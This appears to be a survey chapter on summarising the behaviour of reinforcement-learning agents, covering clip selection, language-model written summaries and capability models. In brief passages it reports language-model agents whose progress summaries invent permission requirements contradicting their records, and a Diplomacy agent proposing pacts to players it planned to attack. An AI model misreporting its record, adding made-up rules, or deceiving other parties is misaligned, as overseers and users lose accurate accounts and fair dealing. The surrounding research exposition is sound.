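Later studies partly support these results. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to Pac-Man agents that use deep neural networks. People who saw its clips were better at comparing agents and describing their strategies than people who saw clips of states the agents were likely to visit. Septon and colleagues asked people what each agent valued most, such as eating ghosts or eating pellets. Important states helped more than randomly sampled ones in Pac-Man (159 participants), but not in a motorway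 driving game (127 participants). Septon and colleagues think the driving game may not allow enough variety in behaviour. Most of the evidence for HIGHLIGHTS therefore comes from Pac-Man.

### Choosing clips that let a viewer predict the agent

The other criterion treats the viewer as a student. A good set of clips is one from which the viewer could reconstruct the agent's policy, including its actions in states the clips don't show. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write this as choosing a set T of *k* states, with the agent's action in each, to maximise

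ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)

Here π* is the agent's actual policy and M is a model of how the viewer generalises from examples. π̂(T, M) is the policy this viewer would infer from T, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are. This criterion requires an assumption about how viewers reason, whereas HIGHLIGHTS makes none.

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) assumes that viewers try to work out the agent's goals. Inferring goals from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and produces behaviour. The agent in the paper is a simulated car whose reward depends on five weighted features, including its distance from another car, its acceleration and how much it turns. A car that gives little weight to distance will cut in front of others, while a cautious one will brake and merge behind.

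The viewer starts with many possible sets of weights. Seeing the car on an empty road rules out very few of them, because aggressive and cautious cars would drive the same way there. If the clip shows the car cutting in front of another, the viewer can rule out the cautious ones. The algorithm picks up to ten clips, one at a time, each time choosing the clip that most increases the viewer's belief in the true weights.

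An exact viewer would reject any weights under which the car's path was even slightly less than ideal. The algorithm needed only one clip for such a viewer. Real people can't judge paths this precisely, so Huang and colleagues also modelled viewers who keep any weights whose ideal path is close enough to the one they saw. They tried several definitions of "close".

To test the models, the researchers showed people the chosen clips and then six new traffic situations. In each situation, people picked which of four paths the car would take, and the score combined accuracy with confidence. After the researchers excluded inattentive participants, 161 people remained. People did best with clips chosen by assuming that viewers confuse paths that look alike. These clips worked significantly better than the single clip chosen for an exact viewer, but not significantly better than eight clips of random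 situations, which the researchers tested on another 28 people.

This seems to be because people overgeneralised from one-sided examples. If they saw the car merge in front of another car but never behind one, they tended to think it would always merge in front. They then did worse on merges behind another car than if they had seen no merging. Performance had almost no correlation with the number of clips (r = 0.03) but correlated strongly with a measure of how well the clips covered the car's strategies (r = 0.83). Huang and colleagues changed the algorithm to include every strategy, and the new clips beat the random ones, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

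### When viewers don't reason as expected

People may expect the agent to do what it did in the most similar situation they have seen, without thinking about its goals. This is called imitation learning. Lage and colleagues built a method that chooses examples for this kind of viewer and compared it with one that chooses examples for a viewer who infers goals.

The experiments used three environments: a grid of coloured squares with different rewards, a small Pac-Man game, and a simulator in which the agent decides when to give an HIV patient each of two drugs. In simulations, a summary usually worked best for the kind of viewer it was designed for. For one pair of summaries of the grid agent, the goal-inferring viewer correctly predicted 91% of unseen actions from the summary designed for it and 20% from the other. The imitating viewer predicted 63% from its own summary and 24% from the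 other.

How much a wrong assumption about the viewer's reasoning weakens a summary depends on the environment. In *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (2019), Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues found that some summaries for Pac-Man and the HIV simulator were more robust than others when the viewer reasoned differently than assumed, but that no summary for the grid was more robust than the rest.

Lage and colleagues then gave summaries to 147 people and asked them to predict the agent's action in nine new states. In the HIV task, 78% of participants described looking for similar cases, and only one participant described inferring goals. Participants who saw the summary designed for imitation got 45% right, compared with 33% for those who saw the other summary and 25% expected from guessing.

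In the grid task, people did about equally well with either summary, getting 38% and 37% right, where guessing would give 20%. More people described inferring goals (27%) than imitating (15%), and the other descriptions were too vague to classify. The 20 people who described inferring goals got 66% right, compared with 27% for the 11 who described imitating. The way they reasoned may not have caused this difference, since people who understood the task better may also have been more likely to talk about goals.

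People also did much worse than the simulated viewers. In the HIV task, the imitating model got 67% of the same test questions right using the summary designed for it. Some participants in the grid task thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, even though the instructions said that only the colours mattered. Choosing the right kind of viewer model is therefore not enough if people pay attention to different features from the model.

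### What each criterion hides

A summary based on importance leaves out routine behaviour. Someone who watches five narrow escapes won't learn how an agent spends the rest of its time, or how often it gets into trouble. Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes based their choice on a single event, and recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is.

A reconstruction score can hide rare dangers. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 equally common states, ten of which are dangerous. A viewer who predicts the agent's action correctly in every routine state and wrongly in every dangerous one would still score 99%. Inverse reinforcement learning can also hide mistakes. Huang and colleagues assume that the car always drives in the best way for its reward weights, so their simulated viewer would interpret a steering fault as a preference.

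A paper on Bayesian policy summarisation in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) criticises importance-based methods for ignoring what the viewer already believes. For example, a clip of a car stopping at a red light may score highly even though an experienced driver would learn nothing new from it.

Clips can also show states that the agent visits very often or very rarely, states in which it is confident or indecisive, and states that are much better or worse for it than those nearby (*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Indecisive moments may reveal an agent's limits. To compare two agents, *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) selects clips of situations in which the agents act differently.

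Written summaries are an alternative when there is little to see in an agent's work. Admoni and colleagues tested theirs against a baseline of HIGHLIGHTS clips.

### Setting the number and length of clips

The viewer's time limits *k* × *l*, the total number of states shown. Ten clips of 20 states take as long to watch as five clips of 40. More clips can cover more kinds of situation, but shorter clips give less context. Septon and colleagues showed ten states before the important state and ten after it, using five clips for Pac-Man and eight for driving.

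The number of states shown after the important one should depend on how long the action takes to have visible results. Ten may be enough to show whether Pac-Man escapes a ghost, but they may not show whether eating a power pellet helped, because the agent still has to catch the ghosts. In that case, it would be better to show fewer than 29 states before the important one and more than ten after it.

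A sensible starting point is one clip for each clearly different thing the agent does. Huang and colleagues' car had eight strategies, two for each of four kinds of traffic situation, so a summary of it would need about eight clips. Replacing a repeated clip with one that shows a missing strategy would probably help more than adding a ninth that repeats an earlier one.

A designer can then test different summary sizes on a simulated viewer. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) describes a method that trains a model on only the clips in a candidate summary and scores its predictions on unseen runs. The designer could add clips until the score stops improving. Lage and colleagues tried sizes from 12 to 60 states, and in the grid environment the imitating viewer improved with every increase. Sometimes, then, the human viewer's patience will have to set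 the limit. In their study with people, they cut the HIV summary from 24 states to 12 so that it would fit on one page.

HIGHLIGHTS keeps the highest-scoring moments it finds, so running more simulations with the same *k* will tend to produce more extreme clips. Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations, while Septon and colleagues recorded 1,000 games of Pac-Man and 2,000 of driving. A caption stating how many of the simulated games contained a similar moment would help viewers judge whether what they are watching is typical or rare.

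## Writing a summary in words from recorded runs

People who watch clips of an agent have to work out the pattern in its behaviour themselves. A written summary describes that pattern, but readers have to trust that the writer interpreted the recordings correctly. Admoni and colleagues built SySLLM, which uses a language model to write the summary from captions of an agent's runs. They tried it on agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulated games, where researchers can check the summaries against measurements.

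Most of the agents play MiniGrid, a set of small grid games. In Unlock, the agent sees only part of the grid and has 70 steps to find a key and open a door. Two others play Crafter, a simplified 2D game similar to Minecraft, in which they gather resources, make tools and fight zombies.

### From recordings to a draft

SySLLM works in six steps:

1. It runs the agent for a number of complete games, called episodes. Admoni and colleagues used 50 for each MiniGrid agent and five for each Crafter agent.
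2. It turns each observation and action into a caption, such as "the agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left" and "move forward". The captions come from hand-written rules.
3. It stores the captions in order, along with the reward so far and the episode number.
4. It puts the stored captions into a prompt with general instructions, a description of the game and directions for the form of the summary.
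5. If the captions exceed the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once, SySLLM splits them into parts that fit. The model summarises each part and then summarises the summaries. If those are also too long together, the process repeats.
6. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, writes several drafts, and SySLLM keeps one.

In *SySLLM* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir say their first prompt simply asked for a description of the agent's behaviour. This produced generic text, so they added a list of things to look for, including navigation habits, differences between episodes, numbers of steps and the agent's field of vision.

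### Choosing one draft out of several

A language model usually writes something different each time it receives the same prompt. SySLLM therefore converts each of its *K* drafts into an embedding, a long list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It averages the embeddings to find their centre and measures how far each draft lies from it:

c = (1/K) Σ φ(Tᵢ)  and  dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖

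Here φ(Tᵢ) is the embedding of draft *i*. SySLLM ranks the drafts by distance and keeps the one whose rank is closest to K/2. The 2025 version used ten drafts and kept the fifth closest.

Admoni and colleagues choose the median draft as a compromise between general and detailed drafts. The nearest draft has the most in common with the others, but drafts near the centre tend to consist of general statements, while those further out contain details from particular situations. For example, a draft near the centre might state that the agent finds the key and opens the door, which is true of any competent agent, while one at the edge might describe at length an odd detour in a single episode.

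The idea is reasonable, but Admoni and colleagues don't report a comparison with the nearest draft or a random one. Distance from the centre measures how unusual a draft is, not whether it is true. A draft may be far from the centre because it contains a correct detail that the others missed, or because it contains an invented one. If most drafts share a mistake, the centre moves towards it.

### Checking the summaries against measurements

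Three agents played Unlock. The goal-directed agent had a wide view, the short-sighted agent saw only a 3 × 3 block of cells, and the random agent chose every action at random. The measurements below come from 500 episodes.

| Agent | A claim from its summary | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Turns towards the nearest key or door | 0.93 | 20.25 |
| Short-sighted | "Follows a right-wall method" | 0.77 | 44.43 |
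| Random | Picks up and drops keys without using them effectively | 0.00 | 70.00 |

The right-wall method is a way of getting through a maze by keeping the wall on one's right. According to the summary, the short-sighted agent moves forward until it meets an obstacle and then turns. A viewer might not learn this from clips, and it would explain why an agent that sees so little takes so long.

The success rate doesn't show whether the claim is true. An agent could succeed 77% of the time by following the right wall, following the left wall or wandering about. A better test would be to count how often the agent turned right when it met a wall, which a short program could do from the recordings.

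Another claim is that the same agent identifies keys and doors "efficiently", but it failed in 23% of episodes. Failed episodes last the full 70 steps, so its successful ones must have averaged about 37 steps, compared with about 17 for the goal-directed agent. Anyone choosing between the two agents would need these figures alongside the claim.

Admoni and colleagues support several claims with success rates that don't really test them. For the MiniGrid game Lava Gap, they list "jumps gap consistently" beside a success rate of 1.00. But MiniGrid agents can't jump, and this one walks through an opening in a strip of lava. The success rate would be the same however the summary described the crossing.

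### What the experts accepted and rejected

To find out whether the summaries matched human judgement, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students who research reinforcement learning. For each of eight agents, three of the students watched a 120-second video of the agent and wrote their own summaries, following much the same instructions as the model.

The researchers then broke every summary into separate claims and compared them. A full match scored 1, a partial match 0.5 and no match 0. Recall is the share of an expert's claims that appear in the SySLLM summary. Precision is the share of the SySLLM summary's claims that the experts had either made themselves or accepted when they judged the rest.

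Overall, mean recall was 0.840 and mean precision 0.839. Five of the 16 means for individual agents were below 0.8, though the paper describes both measures as "consistently above 0.8". Recall was 0.687 for the goal-directed Unlock agent, 0.739 for the agent in Dynamic Obstacles and 0.794 for the one in Lava Gap. Precision was 0.769 in Dynamic Obstacles and 0.795 in Crossing, a game in which the agent has to find its way past walls. The experts also noticed different things. The summary of the goal-directed agent covered half of one expert's claims and 92% of another's.

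All three experts who assessed the Crossing agent rejected the claim that it "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The agent has no action for checking. Perhaps the captions mention nearby walls at many steps, and the language model described this as something the agent was doing.

Admoni and colleagues call such inventions rare, but the test would have missed some kinds of error. The experts saw two minutes of video, not all the recordings, so they could judge whether a claim was plausible more easily than whether it held across 50 episodes. In the 2025 version, the full summary of the goal-directed agent begins by describing its behaviour "across 70 episodes", although the researchers had recorded 50. The number probably came from the prompt, which gave 70 as the maximum number of steps.

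The same summary also wrongly attributes a "limited perception range" to the goal-directed agent, which could see every cell in front of it. The summary of the short-sighted agent makes almost the same claim, but there it is correct. The prompt told the model to work out each agent's field of vision and how it affected the agent's decisions, which may have led the model to assume there was a limitation. A designer could reduce this risk by allowing the answer "no clear effect".

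The summary of the random Crafter agent shows how a summary can mislead even when experts accept most of it. It had the highest precision of all eight summaries, 0.929, but one of its six points has the heading "Predictable Behavior". The agent's results are predictably poor, but nobody could predict its next action, because it chooses uniformly at random. The summary of the competent Crafter agent has a point with the same heading.

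Ordinary readers may not notice invented claims. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers reduced a policy to a decision tree and had a language model use the tree to explain the agent's behaviour. Invented facts in the explanations generally did not correlate with how helpful people found them, or with how well people predicted the agent's actions. The researchers suggest that either the inventions did no harm or the participants failed to spot them. The second possibility is more worrying for anyone who plans to use reader feedback to check whether explanations are true.

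Errors can do more damage when an agent acts on a summary. Language-model agents on long tasks often summarise their progress, drop most of the earlier record and continue from the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that a small share of these summaries contained statements about permissions or requirements that contradicted the record. In one case, an agent recorded a rejection as a requirement to get approval, although no such requirement existed.

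### Preferring a summary without learning more from it

Admoni and colleagues also compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the algorithm that selects important and varied clips. They recruited 200 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants, and analysed the answers of 192. The study used the three Unlock agents.

Participants watched 120 seconds of an agent playing, then saw and rated a written summary and a clip summary of that agent, in varying order. The written summary scored higher on all eight rating scales, and 75.5% of participants preferred it. The average preference was 5.97 in favour of the written summary, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant no preference.

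The second task tested what people had learned. Each participant received only one kind of summary and had to match it to one of three 20-second videos, each showing a different agent. They did this once for each agent. Both groups did better than guessing, but the number of correct answers didn't differ significantly between them on any of the three questions (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39).

Admoni and colleagues interpret this as performing "equally well or better", which is too strong. With about 96 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The odds ratios for the three questions were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, so the differences weren't all in the same direction. The task may also have been too coarse to separate the two kinds of summary, because telling a random agent from a competent one requires much less understanding than predicting what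 the competent one will do next.

Some of the preference may come from the design of the study. Participants had already watched two minutes of video when they rated the summaries, so more clips had little to add. Text also has an obvious advantage on two of the eight scales, where participants rated whether the summary gave insights that weren't apparent from the video and whether they preferred it to just watching the video.

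Participants' comments suggest another reason. Several liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. One wrote that the text had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", including always turning right at a wall. But the agent is a small neural network and contains no such code. The language model saw only captions of the agent's observations and actions, and the right-turn rule was the language model's interpretation of a pattern. The participant took it for a fact about how the agent works.

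People who read the text were also significantly more confident when they identified the short-sighted agent (p = 0.0008), though not significantly more accurate. A written summary could therefore lead a user to rely on an agent more than the evidence justifies. Preference still matters somewhat because people are more likely to read a summary they like, but it isn't evidence that they understand the agent better.

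By contrast, people's answers improved with the team diagrams of Boggess and colleagues, but most of their ratings didn't rise significantly.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a wider gap between how useful summaries seem and how useful they are. They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and betrayal, and used other language models to summarise how its play changed during training. The other models produced 14 claims, including that the agent increasingly proposed pacts to players it was secretly planning to attack.

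Three experts judged whether they would want to explore each claim further and would be able to. The language-model claims averaged 0.90 out of 1, the highest of the three methods in the study. Yan and colleagues then showed language models two short passages from the agent's games and asked which came from later in training. Only three of the 14 claims significantly improved the answers. The experts gave a slightly lower average rating, 0.85, to claims from a method that looks for recurring patterns in a second model's internal activity, but 26 of those 29 claims improved the answers. In a test with 32 people, only one of the language-model claims raised accuracy.

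Yan and colleagues acknowledge that using passages of only 250 tokens put claims about long-term strategy at a disadvantage. A reader with whole games might have found those claims more useful. Even so, the experts' ratings were a poor guide to which claims would help with this task.

These results matter for training better summarisers. *Translate Policy to Language* trains a language model to explain policies, using AI feedback to estimate how people would judge each explanation. If people judge explanations mainly by how clear and confident they sound, such training could make explanations more persuasive without making them more accurate. Admoni (2026) writes in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that the more abstract and fluent a summary becomes, the harder it is to assess whether it reflects the agent's behaviour.

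Admoni's later work measures whether a language model's explanation of its own decision emphasises the same inputs that influenced the decision. Models that were better at a task didn't reliably give explanations that matched those inputs better, but further training improved the match without making the models worse at the task. The measure doesn't directly apply to SySLLM, in which one model describes the behaviour of another system.

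### Who writes the captions

The captions limit what a written summary can describe, because the language model has no other information about the runs. Rules like those in SySLLM always produce the same caption for the same situation. They suit simulated games, where the program has exact information about every object, but someone has to write them for each new game. For a robot with a camera, Admoni and colleagues suggest using a model that describes images. *ATLAS* covers language-model agents, whose records consist of commands and their output. It uses a language model to read the records of all the runs, propose categories for the actions and results, merge categories that mean the same thing, and then label each run.

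Having a model write the captions saves a lot of work, but it makes errors harder to trace. With rule-based captions that someone has checked, a false claim in the summary almost certainly comes from the summarising model. When a model also writes the captions, the error could come from either step, so a designer should compare a sample of captions with the original recordings before reading the summary.

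### How many runs to use

The number of runs limits what a summary can rule out. If a behaviour never occurs in 50 independent runs, it could still occur in up to about 6% of all runs, at 95% confidence. With five runs, the limit is about 45%. The summary of the competent Crafter agent mentions "low variance across episodes" but is based on only five episodes.

Crafter episodes average 235 steps for the competent agent, so five of them contain plenty of evidence about frequent habits such as collecting wood, but much less about things that happen once per episode or less. A summary should therefore state how many runs it covers. A program should fill in that number, because the model got it wrong in the example above.

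More runs also mean more splitting and merging. A habit that appears in one of every ten runs may seem too rare to mention in each part's summary. The final summary will then omit it, even if it occurred in ten of a hundred runs.

Merging can also add errors. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, studied the same split-and-merge procedure on books and court documents. For one novel, they checked every claim in the final summary against the text. With plain merging, 59.1% of the claims were correct, compared with 72.7% when the model also received key sentences from the novel at each merge. When extracts from the novel replaced the intermediate summaries, 48.8% were correct.

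The percentages are consistent with about 22 claims in each of the first two summaries, which would make the improvement three claims. The models also came from the Llama 3.1 family, released in 2024, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. The summariser should still be given some of the original captions at each merge, along with the summaries being merged, because this takes little extra work.

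### Linking each claim to the runs behind it

SySLLM stores an episode number with every step, but its summaries don't cite episodes, so a reader who doubts the right-wall claim can't tell which episodes to check. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir propose adding clips that demonstrate each pattern. This would combine the strengths of text and video and might expose invented claims.

A prompt can explicitly require references. *GenMem* (2026) includes a prompt for summarising a single run of a language-model agent. The summary must give the run's identifier, the decisive steps and the concrete evidence for them. If the run contains only a final answer, the model must mark the summary as low in evidence and not invent a procedure. Such references need checking too, because Ou and Lapata found that the models they tested had trouble producing accurate citations.

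A correct reference still proves only that something happened once. To judge a claim about what an agent generally does, the reader also needs to know how often it happened and when it didn't. Suppose we summarise an agent in the Zelda-like game as fetching the key before fighting Ganon. A program can find both events in each recording, and the summary might then read: "It fetched the key first in 46 of 50 runs; the exceptions are runs 7, 12, 31 and 40." Those four runs are probably the most useful to watch.

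Claims such as "explores cautiously" are harder to count, so the writer may have to choose a measurable substitute or drop them. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, convert written explanations into rules that a computer can follow, and report that the rules perform satisfactorily on some tasks. If a claim is too vague to convert into a rule, it is probably also hard to check.

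Readers could also ask questions about a claim, which Admoni and colleagues suggest as future work. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) use five cooperating language-model agents to answer questions about a policy, including what would have happened if it had acted differently. They tried the system on an agent that controls liquid levels in four connected tanks. A reader of the Unlock summary could usefully start by asking what the short-sighted agent was doing in the episodes it failed.

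## Describing what the agent can do as a list of capabilities

Claims in a capability model are easier to check than claims like "explores cautiously", because anyone with a simulator can set up the stated conditions and see whether the agent succeeds. In 2022, Verma and colleagues published an algorithm that produces such a model in two phases, without access to the agent's code.

### Translating states into the user's vocabulary

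The agent's own states, called concrete states, contain much more detail than the vocabulary can express. An abstraction is a function that turns each concrete state into an abstract state, which is the list of all the facts in the vocabulary that are true at that moment. Many concrete states can share one abstract state. In the Zelda-like game, Link facing up in cell 3 and Link facing right in cell 3 have the same abstract state, because the vocabulary has no concept for direction.

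For a program to produce these lists, someone has to write a test for each concept. For a world of toy blocks, Verma and colleagues define "a is on b" to mean that block a is higher than block b and in the same horizontal position. They use this definition to show that a vocabulary can be inaccurate, because it would count a as being on b even with a third block between them.

A capability's conditions are together called its precondition. For example, one condition of C4, "defeat the monster", is that the monster is alive. Any fact not included in a capability's effect stays the same.

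### Finding candidates in recorded runs

In the first phase, the algorithm looks for things the agent has already done. It gives the agent random tasks, each with a starting state and a goal state, and records every state on the way. Suppose that in one run Link stands in cell 3, facing up. Cell 4, to his right, is empty, and Ganon is in cell 5.

| Keystroke | What happens | What changes in the vocabulary |
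|---|---|---|
| D | Link turns right | Nothing |
| D | Link moves to cell 4 | Link is in cell 4 and not in cell 3; cell 3 is clear and cell 4 is not; Link is next to Ganon |
| E | Link defeats Ganon | Ganon is not alive and not in cell 5; cell 5 is clear; Link is not next to Ganon |

The algorithm translates the four recorded states into the vocabulary and removes repeats. The first two states look the same, so three abstract states remain, with two changes between them. Each change becomes a candidate capability, and the facts that changed become its provisional effect.

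The run also narrows down the precondition. Ganon was alive just before Link pressed E, so this capability can't require him to be dead. It may require him to be alive, or it may work either way.

The algorithm then replaces particular objects with variables. "Link in cell 4, Ganon in cell 5" becomes "the player in one cell, the monster in another", so a fight elsewhere on the grid fits the same pattern. The algorithm merges candidates that match.

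Taken literally, these rules would count every step from one cell to the next as a capability, because each step changes Link's location. The published list of six capabilities doesn't include any such steps. The implementation lets users specify which results interest them, which is presumably how the single steps were excluded.

The descriptions are still incomplete, because a run can't reveal an effect that was already in place when it started. If a household robot always switches off the lamp when it tidies a room, a run that began with the lamp off wouldn't show this.

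### Testing the undecided conditions

In the second phase, the algorithm goes through every combination of capability and fact, once for the precondition and once for the effect. It uses the agent interrogation algorithm to choose between versions of the description in which the fact must be true, must be false or doesn't appear. It skips any version that the recorded runs already contradict.

The tests need an extra step here because the algorithm can't translate a capability such as "defeat the monster" into a fixed series of keys. The agent has no such command, and the keystrokes needed differ from state to state. The algorithm instead converts each series of capabilities into waypoints, the abstract states the agent should pass through, and fills in the missing details to make them concrete. It then places the agent at each waypoint in turn and checks whether the agent can reach the next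 one by its own methods, stopping at the first failure.

Verma and colleagues illustrate the test with the fact "the monster is alive" in the precondition of C4. One version requires the monster to be alive and another requires it to be dead. The test starts with Link next to the living monster, Ganon, and the second waypoint is the same scene without Ganon. The agent reaches that waypoint, which would be impossible if the monster had to be dead, so the algorithm discards that version.

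The test doesn't establish that Ganon has to be alive, because the version of the precondition that omits this fact also predicts success. The algorithm could distinguish the two remaining versions only by testing a state in which Ganon is dead but still occupies the cell next to Link. If the agent couldn't clear the cell in that state, the precondition would have to include Ganon being alive. But Ganon disappears when Link defeats him, so ordinary play never produces such a state. Including the fact makes the description easier to read but probably doesn't change what it predicts about real games.

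### What the algorithm guarantees

Verma and colleagues prove three kinds of result about the finished list.

- **Consistency with the runs.** Some capability on the list accounts for every change in the recorded runs. The list is also as specific as the evidence allows: any further condition or effect would contradict a run that could come from some agent capable of producing the same recordings.
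- **Realisability.** Take any abstract state that meets a capability's precondition, and any concrete state that it stands for. Some series of primitive actions leads from there to the promised effect.
- **Discovery in the limit.** If every possible change has some chance of appearing in a random run, the probability of finding every capability that the vocabulary can express approaches 1 as the number of runs grows without limit.

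The third result gives no assurance about a particular number of runs.

The definition of realisability requires only that suitable actions exist, not that the agent's policy would choose them. This distinction doesn't matter for an agent that searches every possible route. But an agent with a fixed policy may have defeated Ganon from one position and still be unable to do it from another, even though a human player could. A user who reads "the agent can" would want to know that the agent's own policy would choose the right actions.

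The method always requires fixed results and a full view of the state. The proofs also require a vocabulary that can express the agent's capabilities as fixed preconditions and effects, and they assume local connectivity, meaning the agent can get from any concrete state to any other with the same abstract description.

Link's direction satisfies the last assumption because he can always turn round, but battery charge may not. Suppose a robot vacuum needs 20% charge to clean a room, and the vocabulary records only which room it is in and which rooms are clean. A robot in a dirty room with 80% charge then has the same abstract state as one with 5%. The first can drive around until it is down to 5%, but the second can't get back to 80% without a charger within reach. If the algorithm tests the robot only at 80%, it will report that the robot can clean any room it is in, which is false when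 the robot has 5% left.

Adding "the battery isn't empty" to the vocabulary wouldn't be enough, since this is true at both 5% and 80% charge. The useful concept is "has enough charge to clean the room". If there were a charger in the room, the original vocabulary would work, because the robot could recharge first. Whether a vocabulary is good enough therefore depends partly on the agent's surroundings.

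### How the number of tests grows

Verma and colleagues ran the algorithm on the Zelda-like game and three others. In Cook-Me-Pasta, the player combines ingredients, some of which may be in a locked room. In Escape, the player pushes blocks into holes to clear a path to some cheese. In Snowman, the player builds a snowman from three pieces, carrying one piece at a time. The researchers generated a random game for each grid size and used the agent's solution to it as the recorded run.

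Larger grids needed more tests in all four games, both for agents with hand-written policies and for agents that search. The policy agents almost always needed more tests than the search agents because they failed many of them. But each test took them less time, because they only had to follow a rule, while the search agents had to explore possible routes.

These experiments measured how much effort it took to build the list. The researchers relied on their proofs to show that the list was correct. The discovery guarantee also assumes an unlimited supply of random runs, and one solved game falls far short of that, so anyone using the method on a new agent should record many varied runs first.

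### When the same action can turn out differently

The 2022 algorithm can discard a description after one wrong prediction, which is safe only if the agent always gets the same result from the same state. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) presents QACE, a method for agents whose actions have uncertain outcomes. QACE learns what each of the agent's commands requires and what effects it may have, but it needs a list of named commands because it doesn't discover capabilities itself.

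The main example is a café robot with a command called "pick-item". The robot's arm must be empty, its battery must have charge, and the robot and the item must be in the same place. The command then has three possible outcomes:

- The robot picks up the item (70%).
- The robot runs out of charge (20%).
- Nothing changes (10%).

QACE tests such a robot with small policies rather than a fixed series of commands, because the right next step depends on how the last one turned out. Under one policy, the robot picks up an item if its arm is empty and there is an item on the table, goes to the dishwasher if it is holding something, and puts the item in once it gets there. In the experiments, the agents carried out each policy five times.

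QACE first works out which outcomes are possible, without their probabilities. It settles preconditions in a similar way to the 2022 algorithm. In the paper's example, QACE tests whether the robot needs charge to move. It starts from a state with charge in which the robot does move, so having no charge can't be a requirement. In the same state without charge, the robot fails to move, so charge can't be irrelevant either, which leaves only the description in which moving requires charge.

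After settling all the conditions and outcomes, QACE estimates each outcome's probability by dividing the number of times it occurred by the number of times the agent used the capability. The estimates approach the true probabilities as the number of repetitions grows, provided there is a state in which an observer can tell the outcomes apart.

Each capability appears in at least two tests for every concept in the vocabulary. For the café robot, with five concepts and five repetitions of each test, that means at least 50 executions of each capability. The café owner would want far more if one of the rare outcomes is spilling hot coffee on a customer.

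Verma and colleagues also prove that if the vocabulary contains only some of the concepts in the agent's true model, every precondition and effect that QACE learns is still correct, but the list may be incomplete. An incomplete list can still mislead readers. For example, if a precondition leaves out "has charge", the remaining conditions are still correct, but the description wrongly implies that a robot with an empty battery will succeed.

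The experiments measured error as variational distance, which is the average gap between the probability in the learned model and the true probability:

δ = (1/|D|) Σ |P_true(s′ | s, c) − P_model(s′ | s, c)|

Here D is a set of test cases, each consisting of a starting state *s*, a capability *c* and a resulting state *s′*. A perfect model scores 0, and QACE came close to 0 for all five agents in the experiments. It had trained on problems with at most seven objects, and the test problems had twice as many.

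The researchers also compared QACE with GLIB, which learns by choosing goals and trying to reach them. QACE needed at most 4% as many samples as one version of GLIB to reach the lowest error that version achieved. QACE also finished much sooner on three of the four agents in this comparison, while GLIB was slightly faster on the fourth, the warehouse robot.

The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of concepts times the number of capabilities. This product is manageable for both the café robot (5 × 4 = 20) and a rescue robot (13 × 10 = 130). But four of the five agents came from planning-competition problems, whose rules have the same form as QACE's descriptions. The café robot was a better test of QACE because its simulator uses continuous positions and angles, but GLIB couldn't run on it, so the two couldn't be compared there.

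Verma, Karia and colleagues (2023) brought back the discovery step in a workshop paper, *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity*. Their method finds an agent's capabilities from initial observations, then runs tests to learn the probabilities of the outcomes.

### Testing agents built on language models

*Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to agents that include language models. Its algorithm, PCML, defines each capability by an intent, the result the agent is trying to bring about. To test a capability, PCML gives the agent the intent as an instruction and records what happens.

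PCML finds possible intents by making random moves in the simulator and noting which facts change. For example, if one location can become clean, PCML adds the intent of cleaning each of the other locations. It keeps adding intents as testing reveals new changes.

The descriptions can contain "or" as well as "and", and each set of conditions has its own list of outcomes. Suppose someone tells a robot to clean a room. If it has the vacuum cleaner, and is either charged or at the charger, the outcomes might be:

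- The room is clean and the robot has run out of charge (50%).
- The room is clean and the robot is at the charger (25%).
- The room is still dirty and the robot has run out of charge (25%).

The robot succeeds 75% of the time overall, but a user may care just as much that it also ends up with no charge 75% of the time.

PCML decides what to test next by keeping two models of the agent. The pessimistic model makes predictions only for states in which PCML has tried the capability. In the optimistic model, any set of outcomes seen so far could also occur in an untested state. Suppose there are only two relevant facts and PCML has tested two of the four combinations:

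| Charged | Has vacuum cleaner | Result of tests | Pessimistic model | Optimistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Room cleaned | Room cleaned | Room cleaned |
| No | No | No change | No change | No change |
| Yes | No | Not tested | No prediction | Either result |
| No | Yes | Not tested | No prediction | Either result |

The models disagree about the last two rows, so those are the states to test.

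Reaching such a state may take a long series of steps. PCML plans the route with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out many series of choices and spends more time on the promising ones. Each choice is a capability *c* in a state *s*, and the search picks the one with the highest score:

score(s, c) = Q(s, c) + κ √(ln N(s) / N(s, c))

Q(s, c) estimates how far the two models' predictions will diverge after this choice. N(s) counts the visits to the state, and N(s, c) counts how often the search has made this choice there, so the second term is larger for choices it has rarely tried. The constant κ sets the balance between the two terms and was √2 in the experiments. The search runs entirely inside the two models, and the real agent carries out only the final plan, 25 times.

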